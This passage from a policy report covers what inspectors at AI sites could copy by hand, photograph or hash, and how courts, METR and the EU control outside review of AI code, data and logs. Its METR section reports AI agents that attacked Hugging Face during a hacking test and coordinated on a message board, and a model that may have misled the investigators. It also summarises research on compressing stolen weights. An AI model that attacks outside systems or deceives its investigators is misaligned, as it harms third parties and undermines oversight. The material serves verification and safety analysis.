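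Both men rejected this account. They said they had raised scientific objections inside the organisation and that the final report had left out or overridden the views of inspectors who had worked in Syria. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

The 2020 investigation could establish whether the inspectors had broken the secrecy rules, but that would not show whether the engineering assessment was right. The Policy treats an inspector's leak as a breach whether or not the leaked document is correct, and it has no exception for someone who believes that a published finding is false.

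### Can outsiders check a secret finding?

Critics of the OPCW complain that outsiders have to trust its findings without being able to examine the evidence. For an ordinary inspection, this is truer for some outsiders than for others.

The host can check a great deal because it receives the report and copies of the evidence, and can test its own part of any sample. If the inspectors wrongly accuse the host, it can publish its own information in reply.

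Other governments can see less of this information, and independent scientists have no right to see any of it. The Confidentiality Annex entitles these governments to declarations and general reports on verification, but its list does not specifically include the report on each plant. A government that wants more for a particular purpose generally needs the Director-General's approval and the agreement of the state concerned.

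The system is therefore better at exposing a false accusation than a false clearance. If inspectors miss a weapons programme, the host has a strong reason to keep the file confidential, and few other people know enough to object. An inspector who suspects a mistake can attach a differing observation to the report, but that observation also stays confidential.

A small panel of outside scientists could read the full file under secrecy agreements and publish only whether the evidence supported the conclusion. This would be better than publishing everything, because companies would then show inspectors less, and a detailed report on a chemical plant could help someone make a weapon. The Policy already allows the Director-General to give outside experts access when the convention's work requires it. Inspectors who disagreed with a report could also take their objections to the panel without breaking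 the rules.

Hosts would probably want to approve the panel's members, since each one could leak information. But if a host could reject any candidate, the public would have less reason to trust the result. As a compromise, each state could object to a few names on a standing list before any inspection takes place, so that it could not choose its reviewers after seeing what the inspectors had found.

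## What could be carried away from an AI site: weights, code and training logs

The secrets an inspector could learn at a missile base were mostly shapes, numbers and positions, and the treaties limited how many of them inspectors could record in notes or photographs. At an AI site, the risk from handwritten notes would depend on what the inspector could see on the screen. A model's weights are far too long to copy by hand, but a training method that took years to develop may fit on one page.

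### What each medium can hold

A model with one trillion *parameters*, the individual numbers that make up its weights, fills a file of 2 terabytes (two trillion bytes) at two bytes per parameter. To photograph the file, an inspector would need the bytes displayed as text. The usual notation uses two characters per byte, so a screen with 50 lines of 100 characters shows 2,500 bytes, and the whole file would take 800 million photographs. At one photograph a second, that would take 25 years, and New START's procedure, with its measuring stick and signed prints, was much slower. Printed one screen to a sheet, the same text would make a stack about 80 kilometres high.

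Copying the weights by hand is even less practical. An inspector who writes 150 characters a minute for 24 hours without stopping produces 216,000 characters. At four characters per parameter, that is enough for 54,000 of the model's trillion parameters.

The file fits on two 1-terabyte memory cards, each smaller than a postage stamp. At 100 megabytes a second, copying it would take about five and a half hours, well within the 24 hours an INF team had at a site.

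The table applies the same speeds to other records. It assumes a log of 500,000 lines with 100 characters each and a training program of 50,000 lines averaging 40 characters. The *training recipe* is a written description of the settings, data and steps used to train a model.

| Record | Writing by hand, non-stop | Screen photographs or printed pages | Storage needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, one trillion parameters | About 51,000 years | 800 million | 2 terabytes |
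| Full training log | 231 days | 10,000 | 50 megabytes |
| Whole training program | 9 days | 1,000 | 2 megabytes |
| Training recipe, 20,000 characters | 2 hours 13 minutes | 4 | 20 kilobytes |
| Key algorithm, 30 lines | 8 minutes | 1 | About 1 kilobyte |

Real records vary widely in size, but even if these assumptions were off by a factor of ten, inspectors could still copy the key algorithm into a notebook and still could not copy the weights. The training program is a borderline case, because an INF team of ten people, all writing for 24 hours without sleep, could in theory just about copy it.

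A screen can also show data in a pattern denser than text, such as a barcode. But even if every pixel of New START's 10-megapixel camera captured one bit perfectly, copying the weights would take 1.6 million photographs, and the escort would have to help by displaying the patterns.

### Weights: valuable but bulky

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* called the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work. A leading model's weights are the product of hundreds of millions of dollars spent on computing, data and engineering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing them. A thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass on the unrestricted version.

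The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a thief would have no reason to announce the theft and the victim might not notice it. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has broken into a server and must smuggle the weights out over the network slowly enough to avoid detection. It does not cover someone who could walk up to the machine with a USB drive. This is the gap that matters most for an inspection, because inspectors would be inside the building.

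The researchers' main finding was that a thief could compress weights much further than engineers normally do, if the thief retrained the model a little afterwards. They cut a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, and it lost only 1.6 percent in accuracy on a standard test of knowledge. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, though going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The retraining used about 0.01 percent as much data as the original training.

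There is less evidence for large models. At 1.52 bits and with less retraining, a model of seven billion parameters scored 48.5 percent on the same multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 25 percent. Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits might be possible for a model of 70 billion parameters, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not test a recovered model.

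Compression could let a network attacker steal the weights in days instead of months, but it would make much less difference to an inspector. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would occupy 144 gigabytes and fit on one memory card instead of two. Copying it from a screen would still take 58 million photographs, and five million even at 0.1 bits per parameter.

The host can protect the weights by barring inspectors from connecting anything they bring to a machine that holds the weights, and an escort can enforce this rule by watching. The rule would hardly hinder the inspectors, because nobody can learn much about a model by reading a trillion numbers. They would need to test the model or confirm which file it is, and a host employee could operate the computer for both.

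Inspectors could still learn about the model's design from a glance at the file, because weights usually come with a list of the model's layers and their sizes. That list describes much of the design and might fit in a few photographs.

### Code: the secret on one page

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are harder to guard than weights. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, but others can be explained in a few sentences.

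They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism of the *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He was asking for government help against industrial spies at the time, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate from an interested party. But a method that cuts a tenth of the computing from a billion-dollar training run would save $100 million in a single use.

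An inspector could write out a 30-line algorithm in eight minutes. A *data mixture*, the share of each kind of text in the training data, might take two minutes. An expert might not need notes, and none of the treaties can stop inspectors from remembering what they saw.

New START's limits on viewing and photography would not do much to protect information at an AI site. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, security testers tried to pick up sensitive information just by looking at screens and desks. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than the 15 minutes that New START allowed for viewing covered warheads. The treaty's rule that the object must fill most of the picture's width or height would even make code on a photographed screen easier to read.

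The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how much someone can take as text. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. He had copied internal documents on AI chip technology into a note-taking app, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages over about 11 months. At 3,000 characters a page, copying that much by hand would take an inspector four weeks of writing day and night.

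But a thief does not need every page. Before the verdict, Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported that prosecutors said 105 documents contained the trade secrets, while the defence argued that these did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. An escort reading over an inspector's shoulder would also find it hard to tell which page was valuable.

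Anyone with enough computers can run stolen weights at once. A stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to train a model, but anyone who has them can apply it to every model they build afterwards. In a treaty between leading AI powers, the inspectors would come from a state with all three, so their government would be well placed to use any method they brought home.

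Companies also protect their methods by limiting how much of them each employee can see. At the highest security level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, no employee has access to more than one of the most sensitive areas of research. An inspection team that toured all of them would understand the whole system better than almost anyone who worked there. A host could reasonably ask for different inspectors to visit different areas, although the inspectors might share what they learned afterward.

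When teams within a company share information, the RAND researchers suggest using a summary that answers the question without revealing how the method works. For example, one team might tell another how the choice of data affects training costs. An inspector could ask for a similar summary, but would have more reason than a colleague to doubt it, because inspections take place in case the host is lying.

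Source code can also contain passwords and access keys that programmers left there by mistake. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that 5.5 in every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, include an unprotected secret. At that rate, a project with 10,000 changes would have 55 that include one. A photograph of a screen showing such a secret could give the inspecting side a way into the network, and through it to the weights.

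*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that security for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. This is plausible because algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are also in documents, on laptops and in its employees' heads.

### Training logs: a few useful lines among many sensitive ones

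A training log contains both the evidence an inspector needs and information unrelated to compliance. The contents depend on the developer's software, but a detailed log might include the entries below. The middle column assumes that the treaty caps the computing used to train a model.

| Entry | Needed to check the cap? | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end dates | Yes | Product schedule |
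| Total computing used, with number and type of chips | Yes | Size of the computer cluster, likely strength of the model |
| Checkpoint identifiers | Yes, to link the log to saved files | Very little |
| Training settings | Usually not | Part of the recipe |
| Data mixture | Only if the treaty also restricts data | Part of the recipe |
| Error curve | Perhaps, as a cross-check | How efficient the developer's methods are |
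| Machine names and network addresses | No | Cluster layout, targets for hackers |
| User names | No | Staff whom a spy might approach |
| Access failures and security alerts | No | Security measures and their weak points |

Staff names are sensitive because an intelligence service could use a list of who worked on which part of a training run to decide whom to approach. The experts RAND consulted consistently ranked spying through people, such as bribing employees or drawing them into indiscreet conversation, as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights.

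An error curve shows how quickly a model's mistakes declined during training. A rival with a similar model could compare the curve with its own to see whose methods got more out of the same amount of computing. The rival could then judge whether the other developer's methods were worth pursuing, though the curve would not reveal how they worked. One photograph of the curve would be enough, since software can turn a graph back into numbers.

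Checking the cap takes only a short calculation. Suppose the log shows 20,000 chips running for 60 days, each completing an average of 400 trillion operations a second. The total is:

20,000 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

If the cap were 10²⁶, the run would comply. An inspector could record the total, the dates and the checkpoint identifiers in about 200 characters, which takes less than two minutes to write.

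Even these entries can reveal more together than separately. Researchers commonly estimate the computing used in training as six operations per parameter for each *token*, a word or part of a word in the training data. If the inspection report gave both the total above and the model's size, one trillion parameters, anyone could divide the total by six times the number of parameters and find that the developer used about seven trillion tokens. (The estimate needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.) To keep the amount of data secret, the host would have to keep either the model's size or the exact total out of the report. Giving the total only as "below 10²⁶" would be enough for many readers, but an analyst at home could not then recheck the arithmetic.

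The total is also only as reliable as the log entries it adds up. If the host shows the inspectors a page with four figures and hides the other 499,996 lines, they can confirm little more than that the addition is correct. They would want to look through the whole log on the host's screen, even if they could take home only a few lines.

### How quickly each secret loses value

The financial value of stolen weights falls quickly because training an equally good model keeps getting cheaper. Amodei estimated that the cost falls about fourfold a year, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) uses the same figure. At that rate, a model that cost $400 million to train could be matched for $100 million a year later and $25 million a year after that.

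A thief also has to pay to run the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a future in which developers stop increasing what they spend on training and instead use far more computing each time a model answers. Running a stolen model on a large scale would then cost much more than training it, so theft would save the thief only a small part of the total. This has not been the recent pattern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year.

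Stolen weights may remain dangerous after they lose their financial value. A model that can help someone make a weapon is just as capable three years later, and a thief with the weights of a military model could search for its weaknesses for as long as the armed forces kept using it.

How long a method stays valuable is less predictable. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Their example of a lasting advantage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained.

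Such an advantage ends when rivals find the method themselves or its owner publishes it. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, warned against assuming that Chinese advances in AI rest solely on theft, since Chinese researchers are innovative. A host may therefore overestimate how long its secrets would have lasted without an inspection, and it usually can't tell because it can't see what its rivals have already found.

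The entries in a log probably stay sensitive for very different lengths of time. A password is useless once someone changes it, and a cluster's layout matters until the owner rebuilds the cluster. A senior researcher's name could interest a foreign intelligence service for the researcher's entire career. The total computing used may stop being sensitive soon after the model's release, if the developer publishes it or outsiders can estimate it. The few entries an inspector needs, such as this total, are therefore among the first that a host could disclose with little risk.

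### What a hash can fix in the report

A *hash* is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. It lets inspectors record which file they examined without taking any of it home. One widely used method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file contains one word or 2 terabytes. For two versions of the same word, it gives:

- **hello:** 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
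- **Hello:** 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969

Changing one letter in a file produces a completely different SHA-256 hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash unless the file is very simple.

Suppose inspectors visit an AI site in March and ask to see a checkpoint. A host employee calculates its hash while they watch, and an inspector copies the 64 characters into the report in less than half a minute. The escort signs to confirm the entry, as with a certified measurement. In October another team asks for the same checkpoint and has its hash calculated again. The two hashes will match only if the host has kept the same file, because altering even one of the trillion parameters would change the hash.

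The inspectors should copy all 64 characters of the hash, even though this is tedious. The first eight characters have only about four billion possible values, so if the report recorded only those, a host could make small changes to a substitute file until its hash began with the same eight.

A hash hides the contents of a large file well, but it can reveal a short entry. If the report contained the hash of a single log entry, such as the number of chips, anyone could hash every whole number up to a million and see which one matched. An ordinary computer could do this in a few seconds at most. The host can prevent such guessing by adding a long random string to the entry before hashing it. If a dispute arises later, the host reveals the entry and the string, and the inspectors check that together they produce the recorded hash.

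### What a hash cannot show

A matching hash does not show that the file is the model in use. The host could keep an approved model on one computer for inspectors and run a different one for its customers or its army. It could also make any number of copies of a model, and inspectors could not count them by their hashes, which would all be the same. Unique identifiers helped inspectors to count missiles because a missile could be in only one place at a time. Special hardware that held the weights and controlled their use might partly solve these problems, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests that such hardware could support international verification.

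A hash also does not show that a log is true. If the host invents a log before the first inspection, the invented log will still match its hash at later inspections. But once the hash is recorded, the host cannot rewrite the log undetected, which is a reason to record the hash early, ideally while training is still under way and the host does not yet know what it might want to hide. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as electricity records, to test whether the entries are right.

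The inspectors also have to trust the computer that calculates the hash. A dishonest host could program it to display the March string in October, whatever file it was given. New START's host-supplied satellite receivers posed the same problem, and a similar test would help here. The inspectors could first have the computer hash a short phrase they chose and compare the result with one they had calculated at home. But a host could still pass this test by programming the computer to give a false hash only for the file being inspected.

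A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. Developers often shrink a model to half or a quarter of its size before deploying it, because the smaller version is cheaper to run. The two versions give similar answers but have completely different hashes. If the report from March has only the hash of the full-size version, inspectors who find the smaller one in October cannot tell from the hash whether the host has compressed the model or replaced it.

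Hidden marks in the weights cause a similar problem. Brown and colleagues recommend them as a cheap way to trace a stolen copy to its source. If the host put a different mark in the copy it kept for each inspection team, a leaked copy would show which visit it came from. But each marked copy would have its own hash, so the inspectors could no longer use the hash to match their copy to the model in service.

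## How outsiders already review AI code, data and logs under recording limits

AI developers already let some outsiders read their code, data and logs without letting them copy freely. In American lawsuits, the other side's lawyers and experts read them under terms that a judge can enforce. Independent researchers have had access by agreement with a company, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand it. None of these reviewers work for a rival government, but the rules for them have to cover cameras, notebooks and copies, as a treaty's would.

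The table below compares four arrangements. The model order is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*, a template the two sides in a lawsuit can adapt. The Anthropic protocol, from a copyright suit brought by the author Andrea Bartz and others, is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms on which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined records at OpenAI. The European Commission's rules are in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

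| | Model order | Anthropic protocol | METR at OpenAI | European Commission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sees the records | Outside lawyers; experts, after the owner has had a chance to object | Lawyers and experts who sign a secrecy agreement, named three days ahead | Two METR staff and a contractor | Commission staff; independent experts it appoints |
| Barred devices | None by name, but no copying onto any device | Phones, computers, cameras, drives | None mentioned in the account of the setup | None listed |
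| Notes | No separate rule | By hand or on a supplied computer, with no data copied in | None mentioned | No rule |
| Developer's check on notes | No rule | Its lawyers should not read them | None mentioned | No rule |
| Copies | "Limited portions", on paper | "Reasonable portions", as numbered electronic pages | Up to 30 raw excerpts of the AI agents' reasoning in the public report | Conditions set in each access decision |
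| Control over publication | The court | The court | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The Commission, after hearing objections |

### Source code under the model order

In the *discovery* stage of an American lawsuit, each side must show the other relevant documents, which can mean showing source code to a competitor's lawyers. The Northern District of California, the federal court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley, therefore included an optional section on code in its model order. The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a secure room, normally at its lawyers' office. The reviewers can read and search the code but cannot transfer any of it to a device. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that nobody records, copies or transmits code.

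The order lets reviewers request paper copies of "limited portions of source code that are reasonably necessary" for court papers, expert reports, questioning witnesses or the trial. They may not request a printout just because paper is easier to read. The order sets no maximum number of pages, but if the owner thinks a request is too large, the reviewers have to persuade the judge that they need it. Reviewers must keep the pages locked up and may not scan them or type the code into a computer.

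The order has no separate rule on notes, but its secrecy duties cover anything copied or extracted from the code and any summary of it. A reviewer's notes on the code therefore get the same protection as the code itself. The duties continue after the case ends, until the owner or a court lifts them.

The order restricts who may see the code. A company's in-house lawyers cannot see the other side's code, and an expert cannot be a past or current employee of either side or of a competitor. Before showing an expert the code, the reviewing side must give the owner the expert's CV and a list of everyone who has paid for the expert's professional services in the past five years. The owner then has 14 days to object. If the dispute goes to court, the owner must prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need.

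Court rules on confidentiality markings favour the owner less than the OPCW's do. If the other side challenges a marking and the two cannot agree, the owner must ask the judge by a deadline to keep the marking, or lose it. Courts can also penalise an owner for indiscriminately marking material secret. The OPCW's Secretariat, by contrast, needs a state's written consent to lower the classification of that state's information.

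### Training data at OpenAI and Anthropic

The copyright suits against AI developers extended this kind of review from code to training data. In September 2024, lawyers for a group of writers including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed on a protocol for examining OpenAI's training data. According to Futurism, this was the first time the company had let outsiders see it. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that a magistrate judge then adopted the protocol.

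The reviewers worked from an offline computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They had to show identification and sign a secrecy agreement and a visitors' log. Under a rule quoted in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), lawyers and experts could take notes by hand or on a computer that OpenAI provided, but "may not copy any Training Data itself into any notes". According to TechStory, OpenAI barred phones, other computers and cameras from the room, and supervised the transfer of electronic notes to another device at the end of each day.

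The Anthropic protocol of February 2025 covers source code as well as training data, and has almost the same rule on notes. It also allows reviewers to note "particular items, files, or categories of items or files", so an expert who found a pirated novel in the data could presumably write down its title and location but not copy out a paragraph. Lawyers for both sides signed the protocol, but the judge's signature line is blank in the filed copy.

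That distinction would be harder to apply to a training log. If an expert writes down that a run used 20,000 chips, the figure is both a particular item in the log and part of the log's data. Inspectors checking a cap on computing would need to take such figures home, so a treaty that borrowed the rule would have to list which figures they could copy.

The protocol also states that Anthropic's lawyers should not review notes saved on the note-taking computer. Anthropic can supervise the daily transfer and watch the reviewers from outside the room, but it has no right to read their notes to check whether they copied data. The ban on copying therefore depends largely on the reviewers' honesty and their fear of being punished by the judge. Notes left in the room overnight lose their protection, so a reviewer has as much reason as an INF inspector to take the notebook out each evening.

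The reviewers use the computer themselves, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bars inspectors from operating any part of a facility. Anthropic supplies the computer with the programming language Python and several packages for analysing data and text, and the reviewers can ask for more tools with five days' notice. They can therefore write their own searches instead of trusting an employee to run them, although Anthropic still loads the data and prepares the machine.

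To take a passage away, the reviewers go through these steps:

1. They save it in a folder called "Print Request", with the file name, location and line numbers.
2. Anthropic numbers each page and marks it highly confidential.
3. Within five business days, Anthropic either delivers the pages electronically or objects, for example because the request is excessive.
4. If Anthropic objects, the two sides discuss the request within three business days.
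5. If they still disagree, the reviewers can ask the judge to decide.

The reviewers can also write a program to select the passages, and the protocol allows it to run for days. The protocol sets no page limit but requires the portions to be "reasonable". It defines a "printout" as a numbered electronic copy, which avoids the uncertainty over prints and files in New START's and the CWC's rules on photographs. The model order instead requires paper.

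### Keeping secrets from the newsroom

The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The newspapers also negotiate with AI companies and report on them, so confidential material from the case could influence that work. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) lets each receiving party name up to five in-house lawyers who may read material marked for lawyers only. Those lawyers cannot have a role in which they could use it for business or editorial decisions, which include pricing, licensing, research, writing and editing.

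The order lets four named people at The New York Times, including its publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, read Microsoft's lawyers-only documents if they sign an undertaking and the documents do not concern licensing deals. Agreements between a company and a third party can get a stricter marking, which excludes in-house lawyers unless the company and the third party both give written permission.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) puts Microsoft's training data in the lawyers-only category. The judge issued the protocol as an order, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang issues Stipulated Order re Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025).

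Some protocols for reviewing AI data are themselves secret. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), an article by the law firm Debevoise, describes a case in which a court ordered an AI developer to produce training data and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. Sealing the protocol may make the data safer, but it prevents anyone drafting similar rules from learning how the parties protected it.

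### Arguments over page limits and notes

Lawyers complained about these restrictions long before the AI cases. A 2012 law review article by Lydia Pallas Loren and Andy Johnson-Laird criticised "overly-protective" orders, according to Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*. The article discussed rules that allowed only handwritten notes, posted monitors in the room and stopped experts from studying the code anywhere else.

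In 2013 a court hearing a patent suit against Apple let the company require people reviewing its code to take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. The court also approved a ban on mobile phones, after Apple promised a landline. It refused to let the reviewers make electronic copies of the code, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*.

In the other case, a California court rejected Apple's proposed page limits as arbitrary. Apple had wanted any printing beyond 30 pages presumed excessive and total printing capped at 250 pages or 10 percent of the code, whichever was greater. The court also refused to restrict printing to code that was "necessary" for court papers and kept the looser test of "reasonably necessary", according to eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014).

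Apple's cap would have been a poor way to protect an AI developer's code. If a training program filled 1,000 pages, reviewers could print 250 of them. That might be too few for an expert trying to trace an error through the whole program. But the program's most valuable algorithm might fit on one page, well within even the 30-page threshold.

These rulings show what judges considered reasonable, but not whether the reviews worked. It is hard to count the problems an expert missed because the printout was too short. The page-cap ruling does suggest that a fixed page limit is hard to defend when neither side knows in advance where the evidence will be. The looser standard works in court because a judge can decide what is reasonable, whereas two governments would have to agree on that themselves.

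### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, one of which OpenAI had added. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's own investigation were out of scope.

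The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they reported that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also gave them the contents of the message board the agents had used to coordinate.

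The outside reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they checked whether the company had given them enough. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Inspectors could test training logs in a similar way, for example by choosing saved checkpoints at random and asking for the log entries that record them. This test would not reveal a training run that the host had left out of both the checkpoints and the logs.

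The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers used AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free computing credits. The researchers found several errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them deliberately. New START inspectors similarly relied on the host's satellite receivers, but a receiver at a known location is much easier to test than an AI model.

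OpenAI agreed from the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. The private version for OpenAI contained over 100 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, where the rest are paraphrased in curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about how one of the models was trained.

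The report states on its first page that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. Readers cannot check this, but the researchers would be putting their names to a false statement if OpenAI had made them hide something that changed the findings. The facts-only inspection reports of the missile treaties had no such statement, and including one would be a small burden on the host.

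The report also describes pressures that a redaction statement would not reveal. OpenAI commented on its structure, emphasis and tone, and the authors made some changes in response. They write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements, but that they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms for access", and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

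METR has called for broader investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would also examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Investigators would also need the training records that developers guard most closely.

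In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The value of those pledges will depend on terms like those METR negotiated, especially who selects the records and whether the company can remove text from a report. A permanent evaluator could ask for records before anyone knows of an incident, but would also have more time to learn a company's methods.

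### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act (*Article 92*). Each request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing (European Commission, *Article 92*).

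The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reports that the detailed rules entered into force on 10 August. They are much broader than the court protocols. The Commission can ask for the source code, the model weights and access to the computers that run the model. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while using it, and to have every level of access the developer's employees have. The access must suit the evaluation's purpose.

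The regulation has no rules on cameras, notebooks or printing. Each access decision must specify the technical means and conditions, so the Commission could set such limits case by case. The regulation does not specify whether "access to model weights" means getting a copy of the file or only using it on the developer's computers. For a developer, this is probably the most important question in the document, because a copy on the Commission's systems would give thieves another target.

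The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, if this is necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could see the test questions in its logs might train its model to answer them. In an inspection between states, the host would be much more reluctant to switch off logging, because the log might be its only evidence that an inspector had copied something.

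The main secrecy rules are in Article 78 of the AI Act, which covers confidentiality. The regulation applies them to the independent experts the Commission appoints. These experts must keep sensitive information secure, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them. It must also consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can comment on an expert's independence but cannot veto the appointment.

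The Commission may end an expert's appointment if a developer's comments prove beyond doubt that the expert does not qualify. But the rule on ending appointments refers to comments made under paragraph 4 of the article, when the provision for comments is in paragraph 5. The INF negotiators made the same kind of cross-reference error.

When a case could lead to a fine, a developer that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to reply and can see the documents cited in those findings. Only named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file, which may include other companies' secrets. If one of them takes a job with the developer or another company in the same market within three years after the investigation, the Commission must be told. The Commission's internal documents generally stay closed, presumably including its evaluators' working notes.

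A developer can mark information as a business secret, but the Commission may ask it to justify each claim and can disregard any claim the developer doesn't justify. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest. It must first give the developer a week to object, and then issue a reasoned decision at least a week before disclosure. This is much weaker protection than a host has at the OPCW or had under New START, where such information could not be disclosed without the host's agreement.

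### What would be missing between states

A court can force a company to hand over far more than it wants to. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025), from December of that year, opposed orders to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, which the company described as private. The following March, the same court ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million records of its models' output, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These records show what the models wrote for users, not how they were trained, but the court has the same power over a company's training logs. When the Soviet Union refused to let a railcar through the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, the Americans had no court to appeal to, and the dispute went to the two countries' foreign ministers.

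The Commission can likewise fine a developer and, in urgent cases, keep its model off the market. METR had no comparable power. It got the fuller set of transcripts because OpenAI chose to invite it back, and a less cooperative company could have ended the investigation after two days. A treaty could give inspectors a right to return, but a host willing to break the treaty could still refuse them.

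Reviewers are also easier to punish in a domestic court case than in an international inspection. A lawyer who smuggled out source code could face penalties from the judge who authorised the visit. An arms inspector who did the same would have diplomatic protection and could usually expect nothing worse than being sent home, and the inspector's government might welcome the code.

The court and EU rules also try to keep secrets from competitors. Almost any rule of that kind would exclude an inspector from a rival AI power, since the inspector's government might fund or direct the developer's main competitor. An international body like the OPCW could hire people with fewer ties, but the experts best able to understand a training log have often worked for an AI company.

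The court timetable would also need to be much shorter, because an INF team following it would have gone home before learning whether it could have a page it requested. Under the Anthropic protocol, the developer has five business days to answer a request for one page, and an objection can add up to three more before anyone asks the judge.

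## Drafting recording rules for an AI inspection

Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit the training of any AI model to 10²⁶ operations. A company in one of them has declared a 60-day training run on 20,000 chips, from 3 March to 1 May, that used 4.15 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 41 percent of the limit. In June, six inspectors from the other state have 72 hours at the site to check the declaration. The treaty, the company and the run are invented, but most of the recording rules come from real agreements.

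At each step, the drafters could choose a rule that better protects the host's secrets or one that lets inspectors see and record more.

| Step | Tighter option | Looser option |
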